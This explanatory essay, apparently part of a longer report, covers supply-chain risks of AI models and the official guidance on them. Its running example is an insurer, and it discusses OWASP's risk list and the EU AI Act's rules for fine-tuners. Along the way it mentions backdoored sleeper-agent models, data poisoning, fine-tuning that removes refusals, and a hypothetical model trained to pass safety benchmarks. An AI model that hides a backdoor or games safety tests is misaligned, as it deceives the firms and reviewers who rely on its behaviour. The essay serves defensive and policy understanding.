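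Phala already offers a gateway that runs in trusted hardware and issues a signed receipt for each protected request. The customer can fetch the receipt once the response is complete, but has to check the signature and compare the receipt's hashes with the exact request and response, because the word "verified" in the receipt proves nothing by itself. The insurer would get the receipt in time to hold back a letter, but an agent that acts on a response as it arrives could run the command before the receipt is available.

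## How these risks differ from those of conventional software

Most of the defences against a malicious router, such as signatures, allowlists and logs, are older than language models. Programmers have long taken similar precautions with libraries written by strangers. They can read a library's source code, rebuild it, look up its dependencies, check its signature and test it. If someone later finds a flaw, the flaw gets a public identifier, and the maintainers patch or withdraw the bad version. Some of these safeguards work equally well on models, but others hardly work at all.

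### Reading and rebuilding

A reviewer can spot a line of code that copies passwords, but a single model weight has no meaning of its own. It contributes to answers on many subjects, and each answer depends on billions of other weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see all its weights but can't tell from them whether the model would approve a false claim. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a non-profit foundation's list of security risks, concludes that inspecting a model without running it gives little assurance of security.

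Researchers can interpret small parts of what a model has learned. OpenAI's team identified a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, but only by comparing the model before and after harmful training. The insurer can read the chat template, the configuration and any custom code because they are ordinary text.

Programmers can also check a published program by rebuilding it, which means compiling its source code into a file that a computer can run. If independent people compile the same source and get the publisher's exact file, that file contains nothing the source doesn't account for. Nobody could have done this check on LiteLLM's malicious releases in March, because GitHub had no matching release.

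The equivalent check for a model is to repeat the training and compare the weights. Publishers of open-weight models seldom release all their training data, and even with it, a second run would usually produce different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Training spreads its sums over many processors, which may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences grow with each update. The rebuilt model might answer nearly every question as the published one does, but this would not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model also answers nearly every question as a clean copy would.

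Even if a rebuilt model matched the original exactly, the match would prove less than it does for a program. If the training data included 250 poisoned documents, the rebuilt model would have the same backdoor. A program rebuilt from malicious source code is malicious too, but someone reading the code has a fair chance of finding the malicious lines.

Some steps after training are easier to repeat. A program that converts or compresses a model generally does the same arithmetic each time, so the insurer could convert the publisher's original itself instead of downloading a stranger's version. OWASP notes that HiddenLayer has demonstrated an attack on a service that converts models for other people.

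### Dependencies and signatures

A program's list of dependencies is fairly reliable because the program needs it to install correctly. If the insurer's library didn't list a package it used, that package wouldn't be installed and the library would fail. A fine-tuned model, however, runs equally well whether or not its uploader mentions the parent model, the dataset, or the model that wrote the dataset.

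Training also absorbs a dataset into the model's weights, whereas a library's dependencies remain separate files that the insurer can list, hash and replace. Merging does the same to whole models by combining their weights, and the merged model might inherit a fault from any of the original models. According to OWASP, merged models have topped a popular leaderboard, and attackers can use merging to get around reviews.

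Publishers can sign model weights the same way they sign software, because a computer can hash any file. A library's maintainer could in principle read every line of a release before signing it, but an honest model publisher may sign weights containing a backdoor learned from someone else's training documents and have no practical way to find out.

### Testing

Software tests also cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, but programmers can use the code to decide which inputs to test. If a program treats claims above €10,000 differently, its code contains a rule about that amount, and a tester can try one claim on each side of it. Testing tools also record which lines of code have run. If a secret postscript made the program pay a claim, the lines that handle it would probably show up as ones no test had reached.

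A record like that would be useless for most language models. In many of them, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, so asking one question would count as almost complete coverage, even if it tested no triggers.

A change to a model is also harder to contain. A programmer who alters how a program prints dates can trace which other parts use that code and test those. When the insurer fine-tunes a model to write better letters, it may weaken refusals that have nothing to do with letters, so it has to retest every behavior it cares about.

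OWASP describes a hypothetical attack very similar to the insurer's case. The attacker fine-tunes a popular model to do well at insurance work, removes important safety features, and trains it to score highly on safety benchmarks. OWASP therefore recommends that buyers test a model adversarially in the setting where they plan to use it.

### Numbering, patching and recalling

The file-name flaw in Diffusers has a CVE number, and its record lists a vulnerable version that any scanner can look for. A fault in a model's behaviour seldom fits this format. A record could state that a model gives harmful answers to 16% of certain requests, but that rate would change with the system prompt, and there is no natural threshold above which a model counts as "vulnerable". A backdoor with a known trigger would be easier to describe, but anyone could compress or merge the faulty model and upload it under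 a new name with a new hash, and a scanner looking for the listed file would miss it.

Hugging Face patched Diffusers by moving a check to the place where the code loads, and other programmers could see why that worked. A developer can't fix a flaw in a model's weights by correcting a line of code. The options are to retrain the model without the bad data, which may be very expensive, to fine-tune it on good examples, or to put a filter around it. Fine-tuning can work well when people know what is wrong, as it did with OpenAI's insecure-code model. But the sleeper agents kept their backdoors through safety training, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a repair has succeeded.

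Repairing a model also doesn't repair the models already derived from it. When a library's maintainers fix a flaw, programs that use the library can get the fix at their next update. A fully fine-tuned model has its own altered copy of the old weights. The insurer's adapter is separate, but the insurer trained it to work with the old weights, so the insurer would probably have to train a new one and repeat its tests. For a model with as many descendants as IBM's Granite 3.1, somebody would have to decide separately whether to rebuild each one.

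Nobody can recall every copy of a bad program or model. PyPI could at least block LiteLLM's malicious releases and publish their version numbers so that firms could search for them, but people can keep sharing a withdrawn model under other names. Removing a model can also create an opening for attackers. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker uploads malware under the name of WizardLM, a language model that had disappeared from public sites.

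### Where conventional software has the same problems

Conventional software compares most favourably with AI models when the example is an open-source library. Many other programs also lack these safeguards, although their users often have another option.

| Safeguard | Conventional software with the same problem | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Programs sold without source code | Pay specialists to work out the logic from the program's instructions |
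| Rebuilding | Programs that record when someone compiled them, so no two files match | Remove the dates and compare again |
| Declaring dependencies | Code that programmers copied without saying where from | Search for matching passages |
| Testing | Programs that detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel software did | Look for the code that detects it |
| Patching | Devices whose makers no longer issue updates | Replace the device |

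Replacing a faulty model is possible too, but the other four options work poorly on weights.

Hosted services are a closer match. A firm that uses an online payroll service can't read its code, pin its version, or see every change the operator makes. The insurer has the same difficulties with the model it rents. But the firm can check a payslip with a calculator, because each employee's pay has one right answer. A letter can be good in many ways, so the insurer might not notice if a cheaper model wrote it. Hosting has an advantage when something goes wrong, because the operator can patch or withdraw a model for every customer at once.

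### The case for ordinary remedies

A sceptic could accept these differences and still say that they have caused little confirmed harm. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a familiar name and a script, the nullifAI models contained code that ran when they were loaded, and the March attack on LiteLLM used stolen credentials. OWASP gives similar older examples. A flawed Python library led to OpenAI's first data breach, attackers put a malicious PyTorch dependency on PyPI, and others exploited Ray, a program for managing AI computing, on many servers.

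These attacks have known remedies, including safetensors, pinning, isolated builds and promptly revoking leaked keys. An insurer should revoke its old keys before it looks for backdoors.

However, confirmed cases are a biased sample because they overrepresent attacks that leave clear evidence. A password stealer has to send the passwords somewhere, and an investigator can find that connection, whereas the only trace of a model that favours certain claims may be the plausible letters it writes.

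OWASP faced a similar problem when it ranked the risks for 2026. Its volunteers collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and had enough detail to classify 6,639, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had counted only incidents. It stayed first because practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the score. OWASP thinks the count is low because firms work hard to prevent these attacks. That may be right, but people could defend almost any fear the same way, so worries about hidden behaviour need support from experiments.

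Ordinary remedies can establish who made a file and that it has not changed, but not how the model behaves. Suppose Meta had signed Llama-2-7b-Chat, and an insurer had checked the signature, pinned the version and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca in an isolated environment. Every check would have passed, but the fine-tuning experiments show that the model would still have refused fewer harmful requests, even with no attacker involved.

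Ordinary precautions can still limit the damage. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. If an employee has to approve every payment above €500, a backdoored model can't pay out €50,000 by itself. Such precautions help less when the text itself does the harm, as when a letter misstates a customer's insurance cover.

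### What official guidance recommends

Nearly all the guidance is voluntary. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its risk list on 3 August. It ranks supply chain risks fourth, down from third in 2025. According to Invicti, the supply chain entry now includes failures of trust in files, while sabotaged fine-tuning comes under data and model poisoning, which ranks fifth. A firm that read only the supply chain entry could miss much of the advice on what a model may have learned.

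The Australian Signals Directorate leads a group of security agencies that has written guidance specifically on AI supply chains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists partners including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Britain, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) published in March 2026. It is meant to help buyers decide what to ask and require of their vendors.

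The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), an earlier version, matches risks with the categories of attack on machine learning that NIST, the US standards agency, has defined. It gives no category for low-quality or biased data, because no attacker is involved. If a model stopped refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, that would presumably have no category either, so a firm that used a list of attacks as its only checklist would overlook it.

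Governments have done more about undeclared dependencies. An older OWASP entry, *LLM05*, noted that bills of materials did not yet cover models or datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain, in addition to the usual items for software. CISA, the US cyber security agency, helped produce the guidance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes it as voluntary but says it could help firms meet some of their duties under EU law. ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, expects revisions as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

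The usual items changed in July, when CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA says replaces an earlier US list. The insurer could require both sets of items from a supplier by writing them into their contract.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. When a developer uploads its own model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the hub.

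Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to recall a model from the market, as set out in its guidelines on these duties (European Commission, 2025). A recall order would do little about copies already downloaded. The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

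The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the chance of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's working test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

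Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 letters and conversations of about 500 tokens each, and goes through them three times. It trains on 15 million tokens in all. Computing is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of weights is the same in both runs. If the publisher used 15 trillion tokens, the insurer's share is

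15 million / 15 trillion = 0.000001

or one millionth of the original computing. To pass the one-third mark, it would need more than 5 trillion tokens.

If the insurer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit under the guidelines is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The insurer's fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and the lower limit is about 46,000 times as large.

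Cursor may have exceeded the threshold. If a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Kimi K2.5 and Cursor did the rest, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. A company above the threshold has to document only its modification and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

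A threshold based on the computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to changes in its safety. Fine-tuning on small datasets was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and to make GPT-4o malicious. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have also materially changed open-weight models' capabilities this way. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and says it may change its approach.

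The high threshold makes practical sense because Hugging Face hosts huge numbers of fine-tuned models, and a rule that covered every small change would impose paperwork on students and hobbyists. But it also means that the rules for general-purpose models don't require the insurer to document fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also don't affect the insurer's duties under other EU laws.

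When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the data but the provider holds the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case which of them had modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

Another gap is the exemption for open-source models, which covers models whose weights are public and whose licence lets people use, change and share them freely and without payment. Unless such a model has systemic risk, its provider need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on it. The insurer may therefore have a right to more documentation about the model it rents than about the one it downloads. The provider of an open-source model must still publish a summary of its training content, because public weights don't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

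Separate rules cover whole AI systems with high-risk uses, regardless of the amount of computing involved. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. The insurer might do this by turning its letter-writing system into one that ranks job applicants. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that draft guidance from May 2026 treats such a tool as high-risk when its scores are the main basis for decisions. The EU has postponed the duties for uses like recruitment until 2 December 2027. If the insurer put the tool into service before then, it would have these duties only after making significant changes to the design.
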